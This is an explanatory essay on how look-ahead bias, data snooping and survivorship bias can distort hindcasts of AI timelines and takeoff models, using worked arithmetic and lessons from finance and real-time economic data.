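# Look-ahead bias and data snooping in hindcasts of AI forecasting models

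## What a hindcast is and how the outcome gets into it

A hindcast is a forecast for a past period, made "using only information available before the beginning of the forecast" (IPCC 2018, glossary), which someone then compares with what happened. A series of hindcasts can measure a forecasting system's average skill (IPCC 2018, glossary). The method is standard in weather and climate science, and forecasters of AI progress have begun to run tests of this kind on their own models. Some of these are timelines models, which estimate a date, or a spread of dates, for when AI will reach some level of capability. Others are takeoff models, which describe how fast capability grows once AI does much of AI research.

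Hindcasts are attractive because they can test a forecasting method quickly. According to Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), her 2020 report gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Nobody can grade that forecast yet, and estimates of this kind change a good deal in the meantime. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replaced its timelines model, and its median date for the full automation of coding became three to five years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes more of the change in the group's views to better modelling than to new evidence. Three months later the group reported that one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. If a change of modelling can shift the date by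 years, it would be useful to test the modelling, and only past events allow a quick test.

Weather forecasters can run many hindcasts. IEEE's reference entry *Hindcasting* describes how the European weather centre reran its model twice a week for the preceding twenty years, with an ensemble of eleven runs. It also warns that one successful run proves little, because a flexible model can match a single episode by chance, and that later information in the starting data inflates a model's apparent skill. AI has had only one history, and even if a forecaster uses several vantage dates (the past dates at which the hindcasts start), the runs overlap and the person setting them up already knows that language models became dominant and that spending rose sharply.

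### Hindcast, refit, backcast and track record

Several exercises resemble a hindcast, but their value as evidence differs a lot. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) ran a short but real hindcast in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They extended the trend in their capability scores from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year. A refit reruns an old model with input values learned later. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how John Crox put recent growth figures into a 2023 takeoff model and got artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can) in 2030. A backcast runs a model backwards from today to see whether it reproduces the past. In 2025 one commenter objected that the timelines model behind the scenario *AI 2027*, run this way, made past progress look much too slow. A track record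 is a set of forecasts published beforehand and graded afterwards. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is an example, and it estimates that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario had predicted.

The refit is probably the easiest to mistake for a hindcast. Its corrected growth rates come from 2020 to 2025, so nobody could have entered them in 2020. Its answer of 2030 matches what many forecasters now believe, not an observed outcome. Astral Codex Ten finds that answer encouraging because correcting one or two parameters makes an old model look prescient, which is a fair point about the model's structure.

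Backcasts have a related weakness. The modeller has usually set the parameters to fit the present, so a good match is less informative than a bad miss. A track record is the cleanest of these tests, since the outcome cannot leak into a forecast that has already been published, but it takes time to accumulate. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, so the 65% figure covers less than a year, and it concerns intermediate measures rather than the arrival of any milestone.

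Nobody appears to have published a full hindcast of a compute-based timelines model, in which the model is run from 2010 or 2016 on inputs from before that date and its answer is scored. The existing tests are refits, or they cover short spans and benchmark scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), for instance, sorted AI models by release date into four groups of about equal size. It fitted a statistical model to the earliest group and tested it on the next, then fitted one to the first two groups and tested it on the third, and so on. Its best predictor, a single score summarising each AI model's results on other benchmarks, had a typical error of 0.068, against 0.146 for a prediction from release date alone. The paper took care to leave the target benchmark out of the summary score and to build that score only from data available up to that point. Still,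 predicting the next batch of benchmark results is much easier than dating transformative AI.

### The arithmetic of an arrival date

Most of the models relevant here extrapolate from computation, which can be measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, explains that Cotra's framework treats computation as a key bottleneck to AI progress. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. Because better algorithms get more out of each FLOP, forecasters use effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

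Suppose the largest training run today uses an amount C of effective compute, and this grows by a factor g every year. After n years it stands at C × gⁿ. Set that equal to the amount the target capability requires, solve for n, and the forecast follows:

arrival year = vantage year + log(required compute / current effective compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

In an invented example, a forecaster in 2016 decides that the target needs a billion times the effective compute of the largest training run at the time, or nine orders of magnitude more. The rest of the forecast depends on how fast effective compute grows.

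| Growth per year | Years to close the gap | Arrival year | Delay if the requirement is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 29.9 | about 2046 | 3.3 years |
| 3.6x | 16.2 | about 2032 | 1.8 years |
| 10.7x | 8.7 | about 2025 | 1.0 year |

The 2x rate is made up, but the other two come from Astral Codex Ten, which gives 3.6x as the rate the older models assumed and 10.7x as the later estimate of actual growth.

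Moving down the growth column brings the arrival date forward by 21 years. To get the same shift with growth held at 3.6x a year, the forecaster would have to cut the requirement by nearly twelve orders of magnitude, which is more than the whole gap. The date therefore depends mostly on the growth rate, and people in 2016 might honestly have disagreed about the rate across this range. A forecaster who wants the answer to be 2030 can also solve the formula for the growth rate and get 4.4x a year.

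The basic problem with hindcasting such a model is that anyone who knows how fast effective compute actually grew can choose the answer without entering a false number, by using the high end of the 2016 range instead of the low end.

### Three models that the tests concern

Cotra's report on biological anchors, which she posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2020, estimates each term of the formula. The requirement is the hard one to estimate, because nobody has trained a transformative system. She bases it on comparisons with biology (compute anchors). The main group of anchors starts from the brain. As Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains, they assume that a human-level system needs about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run and that each parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) accounts for about ten of those. That gives 10¹⁵ parameters, roughly ten thousand times as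 many as the 2020 language model GPT-3 had. Cotra then uses trends from past machine learning projects to estimate how much computation it would take to train a network of that size. The amount also depends on how long the system must work before it learns whether an attempt succeeded. As Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a million tries at a task that takes an hour require far more computation than a million tries at a task that takes a second, and technical reviewers found this part of the report the most contentious. Another anchor counts the computation that all animals performed over the course of evolution.

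Cotra weighted the anchors and projected spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress forward to estimate when someone could afford the training run. She estimated a roughly 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036, with a median near 2050. Karnofsky summarises the same report as giving about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100, so the quoted median differs by a few years between sources.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which he wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, keeps the compute requirement but lets the growth rate change. As AI systems take over more of the tasks in AI research, effective compute grows faster, which lets them take over more tasks. Davidson guessed that AI able to perform all tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to perform 20% of them. If effective compute grew at a steady 3.6x a year, that increase would take about seven years.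 His simulation gave a median of three years, and rising investment and automation presumably explain much of the difference. With his settings, the model put AGI in the early 2040s, about a decade before Cotra's date.

The third approach drops the brain and extrapolates performance. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, working at the evaluation group METR, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long skilled people need for each, from one second to about 30 hours. They ran AI systems on the same tasks and fitted a curve of success rate against human working time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, it came to around 50 minutes, and since 2019 the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months. (By 2026 it was close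 to a day, going by Astral Codex Ten.)

The arithmetic is the same as before, with minutes in place of FLOP. OpenAI's model o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes about eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. The growth rate again matters more than the starting point. Kwa and colleagues note that a doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years, whereas halving the starting horizon would add only 0.6.

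### How the outcome gets in

Knowledge of what happened can reach a hindcast through information, through choices, and through selection of what the modeller reports.

Leakage through information is the plainest kind. It produces look-ahead bias, the error of testing a forecast with something that was not available at the vantage date. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate by Amodei and Hernandez that training computation doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than elevenfold a year. With that rate, the formula in the 2016 example gives an arrival year of about 2024, even before counting better algorithms. Some of that growth had already happened by 2016, but no one could have looked the figure up then. Recent measurements of old systems can leak in the same way. METR's researchers wrote 66 very short tasks partly so that their scale could measure models from before 2023.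 The horizons they report for 2019 are real measurements of 2019 models, but they should not be used in a hindcast from 2020 because they were made later.

Checking dates can catch this sort of leak, at least in principle, but it can't catch leakage through the modeller's choices. Even if every input to a hindcast comes from a document printed before 2016, knowledge of the outcome may have influenced which documents the modeller opened, which field they used to represent AI progress as a whole, which anchor they considered reasonable and when they started the test. Ho and colleagues disclose an example. They chose September 2024 because they knew that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were about to appear and push progress above the trend. This made the test harder for their own method, but someone else with the same knowledge could start a few months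 later and report a better fit, and nothing in the data would look wrong.

The outcome can enter a hindcast when a modeller tries several variants, each a complete set of modelling choices, and publishes the one that came closest. This is data snooping, which means using the same data to choose a model and to test it, so a good fit may be luck. To judge the fit, readers need to see the results of the rejected variants too. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* compares four predictors and reports the error of each, so readers can compare the best one's error, 0.068, with the others. If the paper had reported only that figure, it would have looked like the result of a single attempt.

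Selection also happens over decades, without any one person doing it. The AI Futures Project says that compute extrapolation anchored to the brain has a surprisingly good track record, and names Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg as early forecasters whose predictions seem to hold up. Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999, and Legg has given even odds of it by 2028 since 2001. Neither date has arrived, so these predictions can only hold up in the sense of being close to what forecasters expect now. Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Whether the method has a good record depends a lot on which of his two forecasts is counted.

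## Admitting only what was known on the chosen date

Investors often test a trading strategy by running it on past prices, which they call backtesting, and look-ahead bias is a standard way for these tests to go wrong. For instance, a firm's financial year may end on 31 December, but its earnings figures come out weeks later, so a backtest that trades on them on 1 January uses numbers that no investor had. *Look-Ahead Benchmark Bias in Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Daniel, Sornette and Wohrmann, 2008) gives this as a typical example. Restated accounts cause a similar problem. In November 2001 the energy company Enron cut the profits it had reported for several earlier years, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month. If a database has replaced the old profits with the corrected ones, a strategy tested on the year 2000 can avoid Enron by using information that investors didn't have then.

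### Picking stocks from a future list

Daniel and colleagues focused on a less obvious leak. Suppose that in December 2006 a fund manager wants to test a strategy on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, over the previous six years. The manager would naturally start by downloading the list of member companies, but most professional databases hold only the current list. Companies tend to leave the index when they collapse and join it when they grow, so the 2006 list is partly a list of companies that did well between 2001 and 2006.

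Two imaginary portfolios each put equal amounts into 500 stocks on 1 January 2001 and held them until the end of 2006. The one that used the 2001 membership list earned 2.3% a year, while the one that used the 2006 list earned 6.4%. A similar comparison covered eight ten-year periods in American stock records going back to 1926. In each period, one portfolio held the 500 largest companies as ranked at the start, and the other held the 500 largest as ranked at the end. Knowing the final ranking raised returns in all eight periods, by up to 8% a year, although in the earliest two the difference in average returns could easily have been chance.

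Even random trading looked good on the biased data. Ten portfolios that bought and sold at random from the 2006 list earned about 9% a year on average. Daniel and colleagues think nobody can be certain they have removed every such bias, so they suggest running random strategies on the same data and checking whether the real strategy beats them. Someone hindcasting AI progress could similarly give their model's inputs to a very crude model, such as a straight trend line. If the crude model also gets the date right, the original model's accuracy probably comes mostly from its inputs.

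Anyone who lists important AI models today will include GPT-2, partly because of what its successors went on to do. A growth trend fitted to the models on that list therefore already reflects some of the outcome that the hindcast is supposed to predict.

### Keeping the old numbers

Economists handle revisions fairly well by keeping every version of a statistic. In October 1999 the US government revised its figures for gross domestic product, and the new series showed faster growth over the previous decade than the old one. Croushore and Stark use this revision in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* to explain a problem with testing forecasting methods. A new method tested on the revised series uses better data than forecasters had in 1995, and it may beat their forecasts for that reason alone.

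*A real-time data set for macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) describes its authors' remedy, a collection of quarterly data vintages, which are datasets as they stood on given dates, before later corrections and additions. The collection can be arranged as a table, with a row for each quarter that the numbers describe and a column for each date on which someone looked them up. A hindcast from 1995 uses the 1995 column and ignores later ones. The Philadelphia Fed still updates its *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* monthly and offers the complete history of each variable for download. Croushore and Stark (2003), in *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, used the vintages to check whether well-known results in macroeconomics depended on when the researchers had collected their data.

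AI forecasters could use something similar, but much of their data comes from databases whose owners keep changing them. Epoch AI, for example, continuously updates the data behind its index of AI capabilities. The updates help people who want the best current estimate, but earlier versions of the data disappear unless someone saved a copy.

The restriction applies only to the model's inputs. The latest figures are usually the right ones for grading the forecast, because grading compares it with what really happened. It helps to decide beforehand which version of a measure will count.

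### A register of dates

The practical tool for an AI hindcast is a register that lists three dates for every input: when the event happened, when the number was published, and when it was last revised. The hindcast uses an input only if it was public by the vantage date. If the number was revised later, the hindcast uses the value that was public on that date. Below is part of a register for a vantage date of January 2021, which includes ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

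| Input | Period or model year | Appeared | Later changes | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs | 2012–2018 | 2018 | A 2022 history has slower growth | Admit the 2018 figure |
| 44-fold fall in the compute needed for a fixed ImageNet score | 2012–2019 | May 2020 | A 2022 estimate is faster | Admit the 2020 figure |
| GPT-2's time horizon, about two seconds | 2019 | 2025 | METR has issued a version 1.1 of its horizons | Exclude |
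| Halving time for the compute that language models need | 2012–2023 | March 2024 | Updated data widened the error range | Exclude |

The register should list the original source of each number, because an estimate can be older than the report that cites it. For instance, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly 2–6x a year, but this estimate comes from a study published in 2024.

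Histories of training compute are probably the most tempting inputs to misuse, because they reach back to 2012 or earlier but people compiled them from 2018 onward. The 2018 estimate by Amodei and Hernandez has compute growing more than elevenfold a year, while a 2022 history by Sevilla and colleagues has it doubling about every six months since the start of deep learning, or about fourfold a year. The two cover different periods, so the later one isn't simply a correction. If the gap to the target is nine orders of magnitude and algorithms don't improve, the 2018 rate closes it in 8.5 years and the 2022 rate takes 15.

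A hindcast from 2019 that uses a published history therefore has to use the elevenfold rate, even though that rate now looks too high to extend for long. Using a lower rate learned later would be look-ahead bias, and it would make the forecast predict slower progress and seem more sensible. People could easily miss this bias if they worry only about hindsight making a model look prescient by shortening its timelines.

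These histories will probably change again. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its Claude models, IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, estimates of algorithmic progress based on outsiders' guesses about compute will also need revising, because a model that reached the same score with less compute must have used it more efficiently.

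Old models' scores on newer tests, such as METR's time horizons for 2019 models, break the same rule because the scores did not exist when the models were released. The newsletter Understanding AI puts GPT-2's horizon at about two seconds and GPT-5's at roughly three hours. Researchers also extend such series backwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds a result for GPT-3.5 so that its capability index reaches back to March 2022.

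Look-ahead bias is harder to spot when a score comes from a statistical fit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by estimating every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. GPT-4's score of 1.60 depends partly on how later models did on the tests GPT-4 took, because their results help determine how hard those tests were. A strict hindcast would therefore have to discard results from after the chosen date and refit the whole scale, rather than only drop later models from the finished list.

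### Algorithmic progress, one vintage at a time

The rate of algorithmic progress shows how much data vintage can matter. It is one of the two components of growth in effective compute, and published estimates of it have risen several times since 2020. Most estimates are given as a halving time, which is the time it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance to fall by half. The equivalent yearly factor is 2^(12/h), where h is the halving time in months, so a halving time of 16 months gives 2^(12/16), or about 1.7x a year.

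That figure comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which measured how much compute later networks needed to match the ImageNet accuracy of AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019, the best one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated faster progress. It fitted a statistical model to 231 language models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7x a year. In December 2025, the *Rosetta Stone* paper estimated the gain at about 6x a year.

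A forecaster in 2016 had none of these. The best available source was probably Katja Grace's 2013 survey *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which covered chess, Go and other established computing problems. Hernandez and Brown quote its conclusion that gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware. If hardware efficiency doubles every two years, the algorithmic gains come to 1.2–1.4x a year.

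The table below puts each estimate into the arrival-year formula, for the invented 2016 example with nine orders of magnitude to go. It holds the growth of physical compute at 2.8x a year, which is what remains of the older models' 3.6x after taking out their assumed 1.3x for algorithms. (A real hindcast would have to date that number as well.)

| Estimate | Appeared | Task | Yearly factor | Arrival year |
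|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 2013 | Chess, Go and other computing problems | 1.2–1.4x | about 2031–2033 |
| Hernandez and Brown | May 2020 | Matching AlexNet on ImageNet | 1.7x | about 2029 |
| Ho and colleagues | March 2024 | Predicting text | 2.7x | about 2026 |
| Ho and colleagues | December 2025 | A broad set of benchmarks | 6x | about 2023 |

The arrival date gets eight to ten years earlier from the top of the table to the bottom. Only the top row belongs in a hindcast from 2016. The other three rows are refits, and would be even if all their measurements were of models from before 2016. The date in the last row has already passed, but that isn't evidence against the 6x estimate, because the size of the gap is made up.

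The figures in the table are not successively better measurements of one quantity. Hernandez and Brown measured progress towards an old and fairly easy target. They thought their method understated progress because it leaves out the improvements that make new capabilities possible. Small decisions also affected the result. If the original AlexNet run had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, with almost the same accuracy, the 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold.

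A change of method can matter as much as a change of task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists a 2022 estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu, also for ImageNet, with a halving time of 9 months, or 2.5x a year. Its 95% interval of 4 to 25 months includes the earlier estimate of 16 months, but using 9 months would still bring the arrival date in the example forward by nearly three years.

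The 2024 estimate concerns how well language models predict text. It covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning. *Rosetta Stone* bases its estimate on benchmark scores, which also reflect some of this later training. It first uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much a model's score rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, then attributes the rest of the improvement to better algorithms and data. The result depends heavily on which family is used, with Llama 2 giving about 4x a year and Llama 3.1 about 20x. Looking at the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate from 6x to 9x.

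Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. So the gain from switching depends on how much compute one has. The researchers conclude that most of the measured progress up to 2023 may come from two innovations that help more at larger scale, although their experiments were small and they had to extrapolate a long way.

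If they are right, the formula is wrong to treat growth in compute and growth in efficiency as independent, and better dating can't fix that. A forecaster who expected small training runs in 2016 should also have expected less algorithmic progress. The 2.7x estimate comes from a period in which compute grew very quickly, so using it in a hindcast would bring in some of that growth even if the assumption about compute stayed the same.

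Estimates also change after publication. Ho and colleagues originally gave their 2024 figure a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8x to 6.3x a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives the same study an interval of 1.5x to 64x after a data update, with the central estimate unchanged. In the 2016 example, the original interval puts arrival between about 2023 and 2029, and the newer one between about 2020 and 2031. A future hindcast from mid 2024 should use the original interval, since forecasters in 2024 would have been that confident.

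Estimates of algorithmic progress still haven't settled. Ho's best guess is now around 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by looking at the models that reach a given capability with the least compute. Today's estimates will probably look odd in a few years too.

### How much of Cotra's error came from the data

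Cotra's forecast is useful here because she made it in 2020, so it could not have used later data. For algorithmic progress, she relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown. She also used another person's summary of Grace's survey, which converted the results into halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown had found because both sources dealt with narrow problems that many researchers could work on directly. Astral Codex Ten puts her assumption at about 30% a year, compared with roughly 200% in later data, and attributes most of the model's error to this parameter.

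The published data explain only part of the difference. In the 2016 example, 1.3x a year gives an arrival date of about 2032. Using the 1.7x that Hernandez and Brown had measured makes the date 2.7 years earlier, and using the later figure of 3x makes it another 3.7 years earlier. So about two fifths of the shift comes from Cotra's adjustment, which she said readers might well want to change, and the rest comes from research that didn't exist yet.

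A hindcast from late 2020 could use 1.7x without breaking the dating rule. But if the person running it drops Cotra's adjustment because it turned out badly, that choice still relies on hindsight. Hernandez and Brown's paper also reports a much faster rate for machine translation, a 61-fold gain in three years, or about 4x a year. A forecaster could have relied on that rate in 2020, and it is very easy for someone running a hindcast today to believe they would have chosen it.

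### Data that existed but that nobody had collected

The hardest inputs to judge are facts that were public before the vantage date but that nobody had yet put together. Hernandez and Brown published in 2020, but several of the networks they tested were already several years old. GoogLeNet, for example, came out in 2014 and needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy. Someone could have run that comparison in 2016, but it is unclear whether a hindcast from 2016 should be allowed to use it.

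A strict rule would let the hindcast use only numbers that were in print by the chosen date, which leaves the forecaster with Grace's survey and whatever else the literature contained. Another person can check whether the rule was followed, but it doesn't remove all choice. Hernandez and Brown cite a 2015 paper which found that batch normalisation cut the compute needed to train a network to GoogLeNet's level by a factor of 14. That number was public in 2016, and treating it as a yearly rate would give an arrival date of about 2022. This would be silly, since the number comes from one technique on one kind of network, but nothing in the register would rule it out.

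A lenient rule admits anything that a diligent forecaster could have gathered from public sources by the vantage date. For a 2016 vantage date, that includes the GoogLeNet comparison. The 4.3-fold gain from AlexNet to GoogLeNet took two years, which is about 2.1x a year. But none of the networks that Hernandez and Brown tested beat GoogLeNet until 2017, so the rate over the four years to 2016 is only 1.4x a year. The arrival date in the example is about 2028 or 2031, depending on which period the forecaster picks.

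There is a decent case for the lenient rule. Grace had compared progress in algorithms and hardware by 2013, so the basic idea was available. Today's forecasters also have organisations that collect this kind of data for them. A hindcast that gives its imaginary 2016 forecaster similar research support may be a better guide to how the method would perform now.

The person deciding what data a forecaster could have gathered already knows which data turned out to be useful. In 2016 a diligent forecaster might have spent the same month measuring progress in robotics or game playing. The measurements can also contain hindsight. When Hernandez and Brown retrained the old networks, they smoothed the networks' learning schedule, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. They also used a version of AlexNet that they believed started from better initial settings than the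 original. A forecaster working in 2016 might have got quite different numbers from the same networks.

In some cases, a forecaster would have had little data to gather. For their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues drew on around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves, but they found few usable results from before 2017. They also estimate much slower progress before 2017 than afterwards. They don't treat this as strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, because the difference is usually only marginal when they split the data at other years. Even so, someone diligently collecting language-model results at the end of 2016 would probably not have found a halving time of eight months.

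Some data existed on the chosen date but were secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) included a curve showing how Anthropic's models had improved at predicting text. A month earlier, OpenAI had released its own curve, which went back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI's staff could have used the early part of that curve in 2023, but even a diligent outsider could not have. A lenient hindcast therefore needs a specified forecaster, and the sensible default is an outsider with public sources and a stated amount of time.

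Both rules are worth using because they test different things. A strict hindcast tests a forecast that somebody could have published at the time, including the gaps in what the field knew. If it fails, the model may be bad or the data may have been poor, and the result alone doesn't show which. A lenient hindcast comes closer to testing the model itself, but readers have to trust whoever chose the extra data. Those who chose it can earn some of that trust by requiring that every underlying document and method was public by the vantage date, recording how many hours the collection would have taken, and putting the same effort into series that later proved unimportant.

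Running the hindcast both ways and reporting the gap is better than running it only one way. In the 2016 example, Grace's survey gives a forecast of 2031 to 2033 and the GoogLeNet comparison gives 2028 to 2031, so more diligent data collection would have moved the forecast by between almost nothing and about five years.

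## Choosing the measure of progress without favouring the one that won

Before entering a growth rate, a forecaster must choose which field's growth to measure. Nobody can measure AI progress in general, so a hindcast needs a proxy, a measurable field or score that stands in for it, such as chess ratings or image recognition accuracy. Language modelling looks like the natural proxy today, but it didn't in 2010 or 2016. A hindcast that starts in either year and tracks only language modelling suffers from survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted or succeeded. Finance researchers have measured this bias in mutual funds, where they can count the funds that failed.

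### Funds that disappeared

Mutual funds that perform badly often close or merge into other funds, and many commercial databases list only the funds still operating. Averaging the past returns of the listed funds therefore leaves out many of the worst ones. *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996) avoided this problem by starting with the funds that existed at the end of 1976 and following them, including through mergers.

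Some of the numbers appear in a later paper, *A First Look at the Accuracy of the CRSP Mutual Fund Database* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 2001). Of 188 larger funds, 42 had merged into others by the end of 1993. The survivors' risk-adjusted returns trailed the market by about 0.13% a year, and those of the funds that disappeared by about 2.88%. Looking only at survivors raised measured performance by about 0.9 percentage points a year. Since the typical fund lags the market by about 0.7% a year, a database of survivors can make funds seem to beat the market when they don't. Carhart (1997), in a draft of *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, collected other researchers' estimates of this bias, which run from 0.2 to 1.4 points.

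Survivorship bias grows with the length of the sample. In the published version of *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues studied 2,071 funds between 1962 and 1995, of which 725 disappeared. The bias was 0.07% a year in one-year samples and about 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. Funds usually close after several bad years, so a fund that does badly in the last year of a sample often hasn't closed yet, while one that did badly ten years earlier has had plenty of time to close.

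Survivorship can also make luck look like skill, as Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (1992). Suppose all fund managers are equally skilled but some take bigger risks. The risky funds have more very good years and more very bad ones, and the very bad years put them out of business. The risky funds that survive have avoided a disaster every year, so their average returns look high in every year of the sample, and they are common among any year's winners. An analyst who sees only the survivors will therefore find that one year's winners tend to win again the next year.

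*The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias* (Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1997) repeated the original simulation. It started with 600 equally skilled funds and removed the worst-performing 10% each year for four years, which left 393. Over 5,000 runs, the survivors in the top half one year tended to do better the next year too.

Survivorship probably didn't explain all the apparent skill in real funds. When Hendricks and colleagues split the simulated survivors into eight groups by one year's performance, the worst group did better the next year than the groups just above it. In real funds, the next year's performance rose fairly steadily from the worst group to the best. Carpenter and Lynch (1998), in *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*, also found that survivorship alone never produced as much persistence as recent studies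 had reported. Anyone who suspects survivorship bias in a hindcast should likewise try to estimate its size instead of dismissing the result.

### The field that survived

A hindcast that tracks language modelling alone has bought the fund that survived. Its numbers may all be correctly dated, but the forecaster picked the field because of what happened later. As with funds, a longer test probably makes this worse. By 2020 language modelling was already a strong candidate, whereas a hindcast from 2010 has to consider many fields that later stalled or that people abandoned. (Forecasters can survive in the same way, when people remember the ones who did well.)

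An example from the blog Dynomight suggests how little the eventual winner stood out. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10²¹ FLOP. By late 2005 the supercomputer BlueGene/L could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at full speed it could have done that much computation in about 41 days. The Transformer and several other necessary techniques didn't exist yet, and there may not have been enough text online. But Dynomight argues that people would probably have built language models earlier if they had known the investment would pay off.

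Adding the abandoned fields back can be difficult. Elton and colleagues checked a fund database sold as free of survivorship bias. It listed failed funds but had no monthly returns for 51 smaller funds, 50 of which had merged or closed. Records of AI progress probably have similar gaps, because people stop running contests and publishing scores once they lose interest in a field.

### What a forecaster could have chosen

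In 2010, board games would have been an easy choice of measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* quotes a source saying that computer scientists had considered chess a good measure of AI. There was also a lot of data. Grace's 2013 survey of algorithmic progress reports that for four decades chess programs had gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year in the game's handicap system for three decades.

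Grace's survey came out after 2010, but much of its data was available by then. NIST, the American standards institute, ran evaluations of speech recognition and translation, and image recognition had the PASCAL contests. Grace also covers logic problems, factoring, physics simulation and optimisation. The survey has no section on robotics, presumably because progress there was harder to measure, and none on language modelling.

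A forecaster would have seen steady improvement in chess but shrinking yearly accuracy gains in several kinds of machine learning. Even within one field, the apparent rate of progress depends on the unit. Grace notes that translation seemed to be slowing when measured by percentage accuracy, but that an extra percentage point probably adds more to a translator's usefulness at 90% accuracy than at 30%. A hindcast should therefore specify both the field and the unit.

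The choice of field also affects how well a compute-based model works. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) estimated that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in five fields: chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. A forecaster who happened to pick a field near the top of that range would have been much more confident in extrapolating compute.

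Games remained a prominent measure of AI progress until at least the mid 2010s. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* was written when Go programs were close to beating the best players. It tracks progress through chess, Go, backgammon and poker, and says other areas, such as translation, are harder to measure.

The evidence of what experts found important is better for 2016. In May and June of that year, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They invited everyone who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 responded, or 21% of those contacted. The survey included questions about when AI would reach 32 milestones, which the team had developed through interviews with researchers.

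### How the milestones turned out

Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, graded the milestones in February 2023. The survey had asked when a leading laboratory could achieve each milestone within a year if it tried, so Levermore compared the results with forecasts for the first five and a half years. The table groups the milestones by field.

| Field | Milestones | At least even odds within 5.5 years | Met by February 2023 |
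|---|---|---|---|
| Board, card and video games | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Writing and answering questions | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Translation | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Robotics | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Programming | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mathematics, music and other | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 8 | 10 |

Overall the experts did fairly well. Levermore estimates that they expected about nine milestones to be reached by then, counting the small chances they gave to the harder ones, and ten were. He also calculated a Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The experts scored 0.21, while someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Making all the forecasts 1.5 times later or 1.5 times sooner gave worse scores.

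The experts' forecasts were good on average but had large errors in particular fields. AI progressed faster than they expected at text and programming, and slower at games and robotics. A hindcast using only games would have made the experts look too optimistic, while one using only text would have made them look too pessimistic. This is a decent reason to test several proxies.

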